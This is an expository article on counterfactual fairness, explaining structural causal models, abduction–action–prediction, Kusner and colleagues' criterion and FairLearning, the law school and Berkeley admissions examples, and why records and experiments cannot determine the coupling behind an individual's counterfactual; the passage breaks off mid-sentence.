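# Counterfactual fairness and why data cannot choose among its counterfactual worlds

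## Causal graphs, structural equations and counterfactuals

Counterfactual fairness is a criterion for judging decisions about individual people, such as whom a school admits or a bank lends to. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another demographic group. Suppose a law school rejects an applicant because of her test score, and she asks whether it would have admitted her had she been of another race. Nobody can observe that outcome, so an auditor must infer it from a causal model, a mathematical account of how race, scores and grades come about. But two auditors can use models that both fit every record of past applicants and every ordinary randomised experiment, and still reach opposite answers about her.

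The protected attribute, A, is the characteristic that a decision must not depend on, such as race or sex. Which characteristics deserve protection is a legal or moral question, and the criterion takes the answer as given. The features, X, are the other recorded facts about a person; for the applicant, X is her test score. The outcome, Y, is what the school wants to predict, such as her first-year grade. The predictor, Ŷ, is the prediction or decision whose fairness is in question. Y and Ŷ need separate letters because Y may itself reflect past discrimination, so a school that predicted Y perfectly could still treat people unfairly.

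### Graphs and structural equations

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. In the law-school case, the arrow A → X means that race may affect the test score, for instance through the schools in an applicant's neighbourhood, and X → Ŷ means that the school decides by the score. Omitting an arrow is a stronger assumption than including one. Leaving out A → Ŷ means assuming that race has no influence on the decision except through the score.

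The graph lists what goes into each variable but gives no formula. A structural causal model adds the formulas: it consists of a causal graph, an equation for each variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables, U. These are unobserved factors that, together with the equations, fix everything about a person. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, describe the graph as a coarsening of the model, one that keeps the inputs of each equation and throws away its form. Take this structural equation for the test score:

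X = 50 − 10A + U

Here A is 0 or 1, and U has mean zero and the same distribution in both groups. The average score is 50 in group 0 and 40 in group 1. U stands for everything else that affects an applicant's score, such as aptitude, tutoring or a bad night's sleep. Together, A and U fully determine the score X. The equation X = 50 − 10A + (1 + A)U has the same inputs and graph but a different form.

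A structural equation has a causal direction, in which the variables on the right determine the one on the left. The formula can be rearranged to put A alone on the left, but the result would be false as a causal claim, since regrading a test does not change the candidate's race. This direction gives meaning to an intervention, which sets a variable to a value from outside. The intervention do(A = a) replaces A's own equation with the constant a and leaves the other equations unchanged. The physical counterpart is a randomised experiment, in which a coin flip rather than the patient's or the doctor's preference decides who gets the drug.

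The assumption that the other equations stay the same is known as autonomy. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) point out in *Causal Inference* that it can fail. Giving patients a treatment may change how they behave or report their symptoms, and then the old equation for the outcome no longer holds.

Intervening on race raises a more basic difficulty, because experimenters cannot assign race randomly. Kusner and colleagues treat such an intervention as shorthand for a set of more specific changes, each of which might be feasible alone even if nobody could make them all together. They mention experiments that randomise the names on job applications. These experiments intervene on perceived race, which is one aspect of race.

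A structural causal model is Markovian if it has no loops (no variable influences itself by way of others) and the background variables of different equations are independent, so that nothing unobserved influences two variables at once. A model that left out family wealth would not be Markovian if wealth raised both the test score and the first-year grade. Real social data rarely meet this condition, but it is useful in theory because it rules out hidden common causes, the usual obstacle to causal inference. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, shows that in a Markovian model the graph and the distribution of the observed data together determine the result of every intervention. They do not determine every counterfactual, so two Markovian models with the same graph and data can disagree about the rejected applicant, and hidden common causes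 cannot be the reason.

### Three kinds of causal question

Researchers sort causal questions into three levels: what one observes, what happens if one acts, and what would have happened to a particular person if things had gone differently. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note on the scheme, illustrates the first two with a shop. Sales records are enough to establish that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss, but not to predict what customers will do if the shop doubles the price, because they may respond to the new price in ways that past sales do not reveal.

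The three levels can give very different pictures of the same situation. Bareinboim and colleagues construct an artificial population in which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. All resistant patients who take a certain drug survive, and all other patients who take it die. Without the drug, 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the rest survive. Doctors do not see resistance, but they see a symptom that only resistant patients develop, and they prescribe the drug mostly to patients with that symptom.

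An observer of this population finds that 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, against 32% of those who did not, so the drug looks very effective. But if a health official gave it to everyone, 25% would survive, and if the official withheld it from everyone, 40% would. The drug therefore lowers survival on average, and the records looked favourable only because doctors were steering it to the people it helps. The third question is how many of the patients who went without the drug and died would have lived had they taken it, and the answer is about 2%.

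The first pair of figures requires only a representative sample of patients. The second requires either an experiment or a causal graph good enough to replace one, with some assurance about hidden common causes. The third requires the equations themselves, or at least assumptions about their form. An experiment is not enough for the third figure because it gives the drug to one group of patients and not to another, while the question is about the same patients under both conditions, and those who died without the drug cannot be given it afterwards. Shpitser and Pearl (2008) make the general point in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* that each level of query requires more detailed information than the level below.

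The effect of an action is easy to confuse with what would have happened had you acted differently, since both involve a "what if". Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example from an earlier textbook. Someone offers you $10,000 for correctly calling a coin flip; you call heads and lose. As a policy, calling heads is as good as calling tails, so the choice has no effect on average. But had you called tails on that flip, you would have been $10,000 richer. The first answer averages over flips, while the second holds one flip fixed and relies on an easily overlooked assumption that the coin would have landed the same way whatever you had called.

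Bareinboim and colleagues proved that if a structural causal model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models, the probability is zero that complete knowledge of one level determines everything at the level above. There are exceptions in special cases. If a variable Y simply copies another variable X, and no background variable makes any difference, then experiments do determine every counterfactual about the two, but nothing about people and test scores works that way.

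### Computing a counterfactual

A counterfactual is the value a variable would have taken for the same person if something else had been different. In *Structural counterfactuals*, Judea Pearl (2013) defines it through the model, by changing the equation for the variable that is supposed to differ, keeping the person's background variables as they were, and solving the equations. The applicant's score had she belonged to group 0 is written $X_{A \leftarrow 0}(U)$. The three steps of the computation are called abduction, action and prediction.

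Suppose the applicant belongs to group 1 and scored 55, and the school admits anyone with 60 or more.

1. Abduction uses what is known about the person to infer her background variables. Putting A = 1 and X = 55 into the equation gives 55 = 50 − 10 + U, so U = 15. She did 15 points better than the average for her group.
2. Action performs the intervention. The equation for A, whatever it was, gives way to A = 0. The equation for X stays, and so does her U.
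3. Prediction solves the changed model: X = 50 − 0 + 15 = 65.

Under this model she would have scored 65, and the school would have admitted her.

Abduction makes the answer specific to the applicant. An auditor who skipped it and considered only the intervention would find that the average score under do(A = 0) is 50, ten points short of admission, and might tell her that race made no difference to the decision. It would be just as wrong to look at how the school treated a member of group 0 who also scored 55, a comparison that Kusner and colleagues warn against in a supplement to their paper. In this example, that person has U = 5 and the applicant has U = 15, so they have the same score but differ in everything U represents.

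Here the evidence determines U exactly. Often it does not, and abduction then gives a probability distribution, found by updating the population distribution of U on the facts about the person. In the drug example, a patient has a 25% chance of being resistant before any evidence is considered. Going untreated and dying are both less common among resistant patients, so the chance falls to about 2% for a patient who went untreated and died. Because the drug saves all resistant patients and no others, the probability that it would have saved this patient is also about 2%.

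The three steps are indisputable arithmetic once the equation is chosen, but the equation itself is open to dispute. The applicant keeps her 15-point advantage in the other group because the equation simply adds U. This assumes that whatever put her 15 points above the average of group 1 would have put her exactly 15 points above the average of group 0. Another equation could turn the same U into a smaller advantage, or even a disadvantage. A counterfactual world is the full set of answers that one structural causal model gives to questions of this kind, and each auditor's model has its own.

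### "Identifiable" and "unfalsifiable"

A quantity is identifiable if it has the same value in every model that fits the graph and the available data. Identifiability can also be defined under any other stated assumptions, and the answer often depends on which ones are made. Suppose the auditor accepts that the score has the form X = b + cA + U, where U averages zero and has the same distribution in both groups, and the records show group averages of 50 and 40. Then b must be 50 and c must be −10, so every model of this form gives the applicant a counterfactual score of 65, which makes that score identifiable. If the auditor accepts only the arrow A → X and the independence of U from A, her counterfactual score is not identifiable, because models with other equations fit the same records and give other scores.

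The definition of identifiability assumes that the analyst knows the distribution of the data perfectly, so a failure of identifiability is not caused by having too few records or too crude a model. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) studied neural networks flexible enough to represent every distribution, at all three levels, of any structural causal model with finitely many possible values. Such a network can match the observed data exactly and still be wrong about interventions and counterfactuals, because other networks match the data equally well but imply different results for them.

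Some counterfactuals pass the test. Pearl's example is the average effect of a treatment on the people who received it. This effect depends on what would have happened to them without it, yet under suitable conditions an analyst can estimate it even from observational data. The hard cases are those that depend on how one person's results under two incompatible conditions are related, as the applicant's question does.

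A claim is "unfalsifiable" here, with respect to a stated kind of data, if no possible data of that kind could contradict it. Records could contradict the claim that members of group 1 score ten points lower on average. Without further assumptions, records could not contradict the claim that the drug in the earlier example kills more patients than it saves, but an experiment could. Neither records nor an experiment could contradict the claim that this applicant would have scored 65, provided that some members of group 0 do score 65. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own method. They write that structural equations are in general unfalsifiable, even with interventional data on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations are compatible with the same distributions.

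A claim about a quantity can be falsifiable even when the quantity is not identifiable. Data may confine the quantity to a range without determining its value, and a claim that puts it outside that range can then be refuted. If nobody in group 0 ever scored above 60, the records would rule out the figure of 65 without supplying the right one. An unfalsifiable claim may still be meaningful, true or testable with new kinds of data. Kusner and colleagues regard the untested parts of a causal model as conjectures, which researchers should revise if someone later measures a previously hidden variable and the measurements contradict the model.

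## The counterfactual fairness criterion and how fair predictors are built

Kusner and colleagues turn the rejected applicant's question into a condition that a predictor has to meet for everyone. Write e for the known facts about a person, X = x and A = a. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every such e,

$$P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a}(U) = y \mid e) = P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'}(U) = y \mid e)$$

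for every decision y and every other value a′ that A can take.

Both sides condition on e, which describes the person as she is and is the evidence for abduction. The left side leaves A at its actual value, so it is the probability that the predictor gives her decision y. The right side is the probability that she would have received the same decision had A been a′. The predictor treats her fairly if the two probabilities are equal.

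For the rejected applicant, under the equation X = 50 − 10A + U and a cut-off of 60, the probability of admission is 0 on the left side of the criterion and 1 on the right, where her counterfactual score is 65. The school's rule is therefore unfair to her, and one such person is enough for it to fail the criterion. The rule is fair to a member of group 1 who scored 45, because he would have scored 55 in group 0 and still been rejected. Advantages that come from A also count as unfair, so the rule fails for members of group 0 who scored between 60 and 69, since the school admits them but would have rejected them had they belonged to group 1.

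The definition compares probabilities because the evidence often leaves U uncertain and because a predictor may include randomness of its own. Kusner and colleagues also considered a stricter version, which requires the two decisions to be the same with certainty. A lottery that draws a fresh random number in each world satisfies the first version but fails the second. The two versions agree for predictors without such randomness. Silva, who co-wrote the original paper, dismisses the cases where they differ as "essentially useless scenarios" in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). Silva also points out that the criterion does not require accuracy, so a school that decided by flipping a coin would satisfy it. An accurate predictor has to be found by choosing, among the fair ones, one that predicts Y well.

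### One person in two worlds

The supplement to the original paper gives an example of why comparing two people with the same features does not test this condition. Let X = A + U, where A is 0 or 1, and let the predictor be Ŷ = λU for some nonzero λ. Suppose two people, one from each group, both have X = 5. The person in group 0 has U = 5 and the person in group 1 has U = 4, so their predictions are 5λ and 4λ. An auditor who compared them would wrongly conclude that A makes a difference of λ and that the predictor is unfair.

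But each of these people has the same U in both worlds. The person in group 1 would have had X = 4 in group 0, but her U would still have been 4 and her prediction 4λ. The predictor is therefore counterfactually fair, and the gap of λ comes from the difference in U between the two people. The auditor can also make the opposite mistake and pass a predictor that is counterfactually unfair. The predictor Ŷ = X passes the comparison because it gives both people 5, yet it would have given the person in group 1 only 4 had she belonged to group 0.

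Silva argues that a comparison at fixed X does not measure an effect of A on anybody, since a person whose X depends on A will not in general keep the same X when A changes. In *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, a review by the same four authors, Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) illustrate the right comparison with two hypothetical people who are identical in every background variable and differ only in how A is set. Their features then differ wherever A influences them, as they should.

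### Variables that A does not influence

The definition is awkward to check person by person, but there is an easy way to satisfy it. A variable is a descendant of A if a chain of arrows leads from A to it. By Lemma 1 of the original paper, any predictor that is a function only of non-descendants of A is counterfactually fair.

The proof follows the three steps of a counterfactual computation. Let W be a non-descendant of A. Abduction uses the same evidence on both sides of the definition, so it gives the same distribution for U. Action sets A to a on one side and to a′ on the other. Prediction then solves the equations for W. The inputs to W's equation are background variables and other non-descendants of A, because an input that descended from A would make W a descendant too. W therefore does not depend on the value of A and is the same in both worlds, as is anything computed only from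 non-descendants of A.

Background variables have no arrows pointing into them, so they are non-descendants of A, and any function g(U) is fair. Most practical methods rely on this. The converse of the lemma is false, because a predictor may use descendants of A and still be fair if the influences of A cancel out, as they do in an example below. The lemma also lets a predictor use variables that influence A. For example, if race is protected and the mother's race is a cause of it, a predictor may use the mother's race. Kusner and colleagues reply that anyone who finds this wrong should add the mother's race to the protected attributes. Some later researchers mistook this advice for a requirement of the criterion, and Silva corrects them in a note.

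Under this criterion, even a perfect predictor can be unfair. Suppose a bank wants to predict whether a borrower will default. People without jobs tend to default, and employers hire qualified people, except that prejudiced employers turn away members of group a. A qualified member of group a who applies to a prejudiced employer may then default on a loan she would have repaid had she belonged to another group. A bank that correctly predicted her default and refused her the loan would be passing the employer's prejudice on to her, which would violate the criterion.

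Silva takes seriously the objection that a fair prediction may not help such a borrower, since the odds against her business are real and she may end up in debt. Silva answers that institutions could share the burden of failure, for instance through public funds or tax incentives for banks, instead of leaving it to the borrower. This remedy is political and does not follow from the mathematics.

### Three levels of assumption

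Given Lemma 1, one can build a fair predictor by finding non-descendants of A that carry information about Y. Kusner and colleagues distinguish three ways to find them, each assuming more than the one before.

At Level 1, the modeller uses only recorded features that A does not influence. This requires some knowledge of which variables A affects, but not of the equations relating them. But race and sex affect so much of a person's life that few recorded features qualify, and sometimes none do.

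At Level 2, the modeller postulates background variables that are meaningful in the domain, such as a student's knowledge, and specifies how they influence the recorded features, with some random noise. The modeller then infers a probability distribution for these variables from the features, and the predictor uses that distribution.

At Level 3, the model is fully deterministic. Each feature is commonly modelled as a function of its recorded causes plus an error term, which the modeller can compute exactly from the records and use as an input. The rejected applicant's 15-point advantage is one such error term. Level 3 uses the most information from the features but requires the strongest assumptions.

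Kusner and colleagues' FairLearning algorithm puts this into practice. Its inputs are a causal model and a set of past records, each with a person's protected attribute, features and outcome.

1. For each person, draw several samples of the background variables from their distribution given that person's A and X. This is abduction, carried out by simulation where no formula exists.
2. Replace each record with several copies, one for each sample, and attach the sampled U to the copy.
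3. Fit a predictor of Y, for example a regression or a neural network, whose only inputs are the sampled U and the features that A does not influence.
4. For a new person, sample U in the same way from her A and X, and report the average of the predictions.

The algorithm uses the outcome Y to train the predictor in step 3, but not to infer a person's U, because a new applicant's outcome is not yet known. It does need the protected attribute to infer U from the features, so a counterfactually fair predictor differs from one that ignores a protected attribute such as race.

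Later methods use counterfactuals more directly. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes two of them. Zuo and colleagues' method computes a representation of the person in each world and combines these representations with an operation that ignores their order, such as the mean. Zhou and colleagues' method averages the predictions from the different worlds, weighted by how common each value of the protected attribute is. In the simplest case, the school would average the applicant's actual score of 55 and her counterfactual score of 65, and judge her by the average, 60. Had she belonged to group 0, her actual score would have been 65 and her counterfactual score 55, so the average would have been the same. The school still needs a structural equation to compute the 65, so these methods need the same kind of causal model as FairLearning.

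### Why leaving out race can make a prediction unfair

Kusner and colleagues illustrate the use of A with a car insurer that wants to predict each driver's accident rate, Y. Aggressive drivers, those with high U, have more accidents and also tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, for reasons unrelated to driving, and have no more accidents than anyone else. Let X be the preference for red cars, and suppose that U is independent of A and that

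X = αA + βU and Y = γU,

where none of the three coefficients is zero.

An insurer that wants to avoid discrimination might leave race out and regress Y on X alone, which means fitting the straight line that best predicts Y from X. The slope of that line is

$$\lambda = \frac{\beta\gamma v_U}{\alpha^2 v_A + \beta^2 v_U},$$

where $v_U$ and $v_A$ are the variances of U and A. The slope is not zero, so the prediction contains the term λαA and changes when A changes. The policy is unfair although the insurer never looked at race.

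If the insurer regresses Y on both X and A, the coefficients are γ/β for X and −αγ/β for A. Substituting the equation for X gives

$$\hat{Y} = \frac{\gamma}{\beta}(\alpha A + \beta U) - \frac{\alpha\gamma}{\beta}A = \gamma U.$$

The two terms in A cancel, leaving a multiple of U. This multiple is fair by Lemma 1 and, in this idealised case, also predicts the accident rate perfectly.

For example, suppose α = 2, β = 1 and γ = 3, with half of the drivers in each group and a variance of 1 for U. The regression on X alone has a slope of 1.5, so it predicts 3 more accidents (in whatever units Y has) for a driver in group 1 than for the same driver in group 0. The regression on both variables gives Ŷ = 3X − 6A, which equals 3U for every driver. The negative coefficient on A removes the part of the preference for red cars that is unrelated to driving.

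Ordinary regression is fair here because neither A nor X directly affects Y. Kusner and colleagues then vary the example. Suppose that A is gender and that discrimination directly affects graduates' success, so that Y = γU + ηA. A regression on X and A then reproduces γU + ηA, including the discrimination. Or suppose that A is race and X is a neighbourhood where heavier policing leads to more arrests, so that Y = γU + θX. The regression then reproduces θX, which includes the influence of race on where people live. In both cases the modeller must first extract U and then predict from U alone, as FairLearning does.

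### The law school study

Kusner and colleagues tried the method on a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 law schools in the United States. About 44% of the students are women and 16% are not white, according to *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025), which reuses the dataset. The task is to predict a student's first-year average (FYA) from two protected attributes, race and sex, and two scores, the law school entrance exam score (LSAT) and the earlier grade-point average (GPA). Level 1 is of no use here because the researchers believe that race and sex influence all the recorded scores.

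Their Level 2 model postulates a background variable K, the student's knowledge, which influences all three scores. With R for race and S for sex, it reads:

$$\text{GPA} \sim \mathcal{N}(b_1 + k_1 K + r_1 R + s_1 S,\ \sigma)$$

$$\text{LSAT} \sim \text{Poisson}(\exp(b_2 + k_2 K + r_2 R + s_2 S))$$

$$\text{FYA} \sim \mathcal{N}(k_3 K + r_3 R + s_3 S,\ 1)$$

$$K \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the normal distribution, the Poisson distribution is a standard model for counts, and the lowercase coefficients are estimated from the data. The model assumes that knowledge has the same distribution in every group, so it attributes any difference between the groups' average scores to the influence of race and sex on the scores. The predictor that uses the inferred K is called Fair K.

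The Level 3 model has no knowledge variable. Each score is a sum of group effects and an error that is independent of race and sex:

$$\text{GPA} = b_1 + r_1 R + s_1 S + \epsilon_1$$

$$\text{LSAT} = b_2 + r_2 R + s_2 S + \epsilon_2$$

$$\text{FYA} = b_3 + r_3 R + s_3 S + \epsilon_3$$

The researchers estimated the errors by predicting GPA and LSAT from race and sex alone and subtracting the predictions from the actual scores. The Fair Add predictor is built on these two differences, so its output depends on how far students score above or below the predictions for their race and sex.

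The researchers trained each predictor on 80% of the students and measured its root-mean-square error on the other 20%. This error is a typical distance between predicted and actual first-year averages.

| Predictor | Based on | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | all features, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | LSAT and GPA only | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | additive errors | 0.918 |
| Fair K | latent knowledge | 0.929 |

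The fair predictors' errors are about 5% and 6% larger than those of the predictor that uses everything, which Kusner and colleagues regard as a small loss of accuracy. Even these figures may overstate the loss, because the errors are measured against the students' actual first-year averages. The researchers consider those averages biased, so a predictor would look less accurate simply for not reproducing the bias.

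The researchers could not measure fairness directly from the records, as they could accuracy. To test whether Full and Unaware were fair, they assumed that the Level 2 model was the true model of the world. They fitted it to the records, generated artificial students with their original race and sex and again with one of these changed, and compared the predicted grades. Swapping white students with black, Asian or Mexican students shifted the predictions of both, though Unaware came closer to being fair. Swapping men with women made almost no difference, because sex had only a weak influence on the scores in the fitted model (weights of 0.93 for men and 1.06 for women on GPA, and 1.1 for both on the LSAT).

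So the unfairness they found is unfairness according to the Level 2 model. Kusner and colleagues anticipated the complaint that a method will naturally do well when its own assumptions hold, and they call it unwarranted. They argue that machine learning researchers usually assess causal methods by simulating data from a true model in the family that the method covers, to see how competing methods behave with limited data when the assumptions hold. They treat validating the assumptions as a separate step, with a large literature of methods that practitioners can apply before they run FairLearning.

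This is a reasonable defence of the experiment as a test of an algorithm, but unless the validation succeeds, it gives no reason to believe that any actual student would have received a different prediction had she been of another race. Whether a predictor is fair can depend even on which of the researchers' own two models is true. In the Level 2 model, race multiplies the expected LSAT score instead of adding to it. Suppose that two groups average 40 and 30 points, and that a student's knowledge would put her 10% above average in either group. She would lead by 4 points in one group and by 3 in the other, so a predictor that relies on her lead in points would give her different predictions in the two worlds. Fair Add is therefore fair if the Level 3 model is true, but generally unfair if the Level 2 model is true.

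Kim and Kim (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets*, reran FairLearning at Level 2 on 20,798 of these records. They compared the groups' predictions using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average amount by which one group's predictions would have to move to match the other's. The distance was 1.03 for a model that used race and sex, 0.47 for one that omitted them, and 0.13 for the counterfactual model. The method narrows the gap between groups, but a small gap does not establish that each person would have received the same prediction in the counterfactual world, because the distance compares different people.

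A wrong model can also defeat the method in a way that can be detected in the records. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, considered a modeller who fits linear equations when A in fact combines nonlinearly with another factor. The inferred background variable absorbs the missing term, so it differs between the groups even though the model assumes that it does not. A predictor built on this variable brings back the influence of A that it was meant to remove. Chiappa and Gillam criticise the original method for having no safeguard against this, and add a training penalty that pushes the inferred variables towards independence from A.

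Kusner and colleagues had already criticised a similar penalty in others' earlier work as neither necessary nor sufficient for counterfactual fairness. They argued that the inferred U needs no correction if a causal mechanism justifies the model. That is true of a correct model, but Chiappa and Gillam's point concerns incorrect ones. Their penalty also lowers accuracy. On a dataset of 48,842 people, where the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000, their fair predictor was about 82% accurate before the penalty took effect. Its accuracy fell to 80% after moderate further training and eventually to 74%, no better than a trivial classifier.

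### When some influences of A are acceptable

The criterion so far treats every influence of A on the decision as unfair, whatever route it takes. An admissions case suggests that this can be too strict. The University of California, Berkeley had 12,763 applicants for graduate study in the autumn of 1973, and it admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women. Within departments, however, the rates for men and women did not differ significantly. Women had applied more often than men to departments that rejected most of their applicants.

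In a simple causal graph of this case, sex (A) influences the choice of department (X), which influences admission (Ŷ). A woman who applied to a competitive department might have chosen a less competitive one had she been a man, and might then have got in. Under the original criterion, her rejection is therefore unfair even if the committee ignored her sex. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) proves that in this case the criterion requires equal overall admission rates for men and women, known as demographic parity.

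Kusner and colleagues deal with this in their supplement. The modeller first decides which paths from A to the decision are unfair. Write $X_F$ for the features that lie on none of the unfair paths. The path-specific version of the criterion holds these features at their actual values, $x_F$, in both worlds:

$$P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a,\, X_F \leftarrow x_F}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a) = P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a',\, X_F \leftarrow x_F}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a)$$

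If no path is acceptable, $X_F$ is empty and the definition reduces to the original one. In the Berkeley case, if the choice of department is acceptable, the auditor asks whether a woman who applied to a department would have received the same decision as a man who applied to the same department. A committee that ignores sex passes this test, but a direct arrow A → Ŷ, which represents discrimination by the committee, is still unfair.

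Sometimes an acceptable feature influences an unfair one. Loftus and colleagues add funding to the example, and suppose that it depends on the department but also, unfairly, on the applicant's sex. Let $X_2$ be the department and $X_1$ the funding. For a woman, with a for her actual sex and a′ for the other, the relevant counterfactual decision is

$$\hat{Y}(a', X_1(a', X_2(a)), X_2(a)).$$

The innermost term, $X_2(a)$, is the department she actually chose. $X_1(a', X_2(a))$ is the funding she would have received as a man applying to that department. The decision is then computed as if she were male and had that funding, with her department unchanged. A predictor can satisfy the criterion by using department freely and replacing actual funding with quantities that do not depend on her actual sex. For example, it can use both the funding she would have received as a woman and the funding she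 would have received as a man, as long as each always takes the same place in the formula.

Chiappa and Gillam's method makes a similar correction. It infers a person's background variables and recomputes the affected features with A changed only along the unfair arrows, which preserves the acceptable information in those features. They tested it on records of 4,526 Berkeley applicants, which they altered to add direct discrimination against women. A predictor that used both sex and department got 71.6% of the decisions right, and one that used only department got 67.9% right. Their method reached 67.1%, so it removed the added bias with little other loss of accuracy. For this test, they knew both the graph and the bias in advance.

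With real admissions, the first difficulty is deciding which paths are acceptable. Kusner and colleagues accept the path through choice of department if the applicant controls that choice. The statisticians who first analysed the Berkeley records were less comfortable with that idea, and wrote that women were "shunted by their socialisation and education" towards crowded and poorly funded fields. Loftus and colleagues quote this passage and grant that the influences behind the choice can still make the outcome unfair. They call accepting the path a judgement call. Two auditors who agree on every equation can therefore reach different verdicts if they disagree about how freely applicants chose their departments.

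The graph may also be missing a hidden common cause of department choice and admission, such as an applicant's technical skill in the field. If so, men and women within one department may differ in skill, and comparing their admission rates no longer isolates the effect of sex. Bhadane and colleagues found that the path-specific criterion implies that admission is independent of sex within each department if there are no such hidden causes, but implies only a weaker set of inequalities if there are. A violation of these inequalities would have proved unfairness, but the records from the six largest departments satisfy them comfortably. Models with and without direct discrimination both fit the records, so Bhadane and colleagues conclude that the fairness of the Berkeley admissions cannot be decided from these data.

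## Why one causal graph allows many counterfactual worlds

The law-school study had to assume its equations, and would have had to even with a larger survey. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that even experiments on every variable cannot, in general, identify a single set of structural equations. Some differences between the possible sets are harmless. For example, measuring U in different units changes the equation but none of its consequences. The differences that matter for fairness are in how the score a person would get in one group relates to the score the same person would get in the other.

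Let $X_0$ be the test score a person would have in group 0 and $X_1$ the score the same person would have in group 1. Each past applicant belongs to one group and contributes one score, so the records determine the separate distributions of $X_0$ and $X_1$ (assuming no hidden common causes) but not their joint distribution. The rejected applicant knows where she stands among members of group 1 and asks where she would have stood among members of group 0. Answering her requires a coupling, a joint distribution of $(X_0, X_1)$ that links each person's score in one group to the same person's score in the other.

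The auditor is in a similar position to a teacher who has a list of maths marks and a list of French marks, both without names. The lists show how hard each exam was but not whether the best mathematicians are also the best at French. The teacher can find out by asking for the names, but the auditor has no way to match scores across groups because nobody sits the test as a member of both.

### One applicant under many couplings

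Suppose that test scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups, and that the mean is 50 in group 0 and 40 in group 1. The applicant belongs to group 1 and scored 55. To build a whole family of models for this case, give every applicant two background variables, V and W, which are independent of each other and of A. Both are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then pick a number r from −1 to 1 and let

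$$X = \begin{cases} 40 + 10V & \text{if } A = 1,\\ 50 + 10\left(rV + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,W\right) & \text{if } A = 0. \end{cases}$$

The expression in large brackets has variance r² + (1 − r²) = 1 whatever r is, so every model in the family gives both groups the right distribution of scores. Since r is the correlation between $X_0$ and $X_1$, it determines how closely a person's standing in one group matches their standing in the other.

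The counterfactual takes the usual three steps. In abduction, 55 = 40 + 10V gives V = 1.5. The score contains no information about W, which does not appear in the equation for group 1. Action sets A to 0, and prediction gives

$$X_0 = 50 + 15r + 10\sqrt{1-r^2}\,W.$$

Her counterfactual score therefore has mean 50 + 15r and standard deviation 10√(1 − r²). At r = 1, it is exactly 65, and the model is the earlier additive equation X = 50 − 10A + U, with U = 10V. At r = 0, her standing in group 1 gives no information about her standing in group 0, so her expected score is group 0's average, 50. At r = −1, the model reverses everyone's standing, and she would have scored 35.

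Suppose the school now drops its flat cut-off of 60 and admits anyone who scores at least 10 points above the mean of their own group. That means 60 for group 0 and 50 for group 1, so the school admits the applicant with her 55. In the other world it would admit her if $X_0$ were at least 60. For r strictly between −1 and 1, the probability of this is

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{10 - 15r}{10\sqrt{1-r^2}}\right),$$

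where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. At the two extremes her score is certain and needs no formula.

| Correlation r | Mean counterfactual score | Standard deviation | Chance of admission in the other world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 63.5 | 4.4 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 57.5 | 8.7 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 50 | 10 | 0.16 |
| −0.5 | 42.5 | 8.7 | 0.02 |
| −1 | 35 | 0 | 0 |

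Counterfactual fairness requires the last column to equal her actual chance of admission, which is 1, so within this family the rule is fair only at r = 1. At that value, the school in effect admits everyone whose V is at least 1, and V does not depend on the group. A coupling outside the family also makes the rule fair if it never moves anyone across the cut-off. For example, it could shuffle scores among the admitted applicants and, separately, among the rejected applicants.

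Whether the old cut-off of 60, which she failed, was fair to her also depends on r. An auditor who believes that r = 1 will say it was unfair to her, since she would have scored 65 in the other group. An auditor who believes that r = −1 will say it was not, since she would have scored 35 and still failed, though this auditor would still find the cut-off unfair to other people. The two auditors also disagree about her under the other rule, but with their verdicts reversed.

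It is reasonable to dismiss r = −1. It would mean that whatever helps a person do well in one group holds the same person back equally in the other, which is hard to believe of aptitude or diligence. But that judgement comes from general knowledge of people, not from the scores. It also does little to rule out values just below 1. Had the applicant belonged to the other group, she might have gone to another school and had other teachers, some of whom would have suited her better than others. A correlation of 0.9 allows for this kind of luck, and implies about a one in five chance that the new rule would have rejected her.

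### Why records and experiments do not reveal the correlation

All these models have the same causal graph. It has arrows from A to X and from both to the decision Ŷ, since the new rule uses the group as well as the score. The models also produce the same records, because r does not affect the distribution of scores within either group.

Assigning people to groups by flipping a coin would not reveal r. Because V and W are independent of A, scores would have mean 40 in group 1 and mean 50 in group 0, with standard deviation 10 in both, for every r. An experimenter could also set the score directly, say by changing the mark on an application and watching what the school does. But this replaces the equation for X, the only one that contains r, so the result depends only on the admission rule. Setting the group and the score together would not reveal r either. The covariance of $X_0$ and $X_1$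 is 100r, but estimating it requires both values for the same person, and we can observe only one.

De Lara distinguishes this obstacle from the more familiar one that nobody can assign race at random. Without random assignment, it is hard to test the arrows in the graph that start at race. Randomising race would remove that difficulty, but it would still be impossible to observe how the same individual would have fared with another race.

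In every Markovian model the graph and the records fix the results of all such experiments, and the reason lies in how the model produces each variable. The equation for a variable takes in its direct causes and a background variable of its own, which is independent of those causes. People who happen to have a certain combination of causes are therefore no different, in their background variables, from people on whom an experimenter imposed that combination. So the distribution of the variable among the first set of people, which is in the records, is also the distribution that the experiment would produce. For the admissions graph, the distribution of the records is the product

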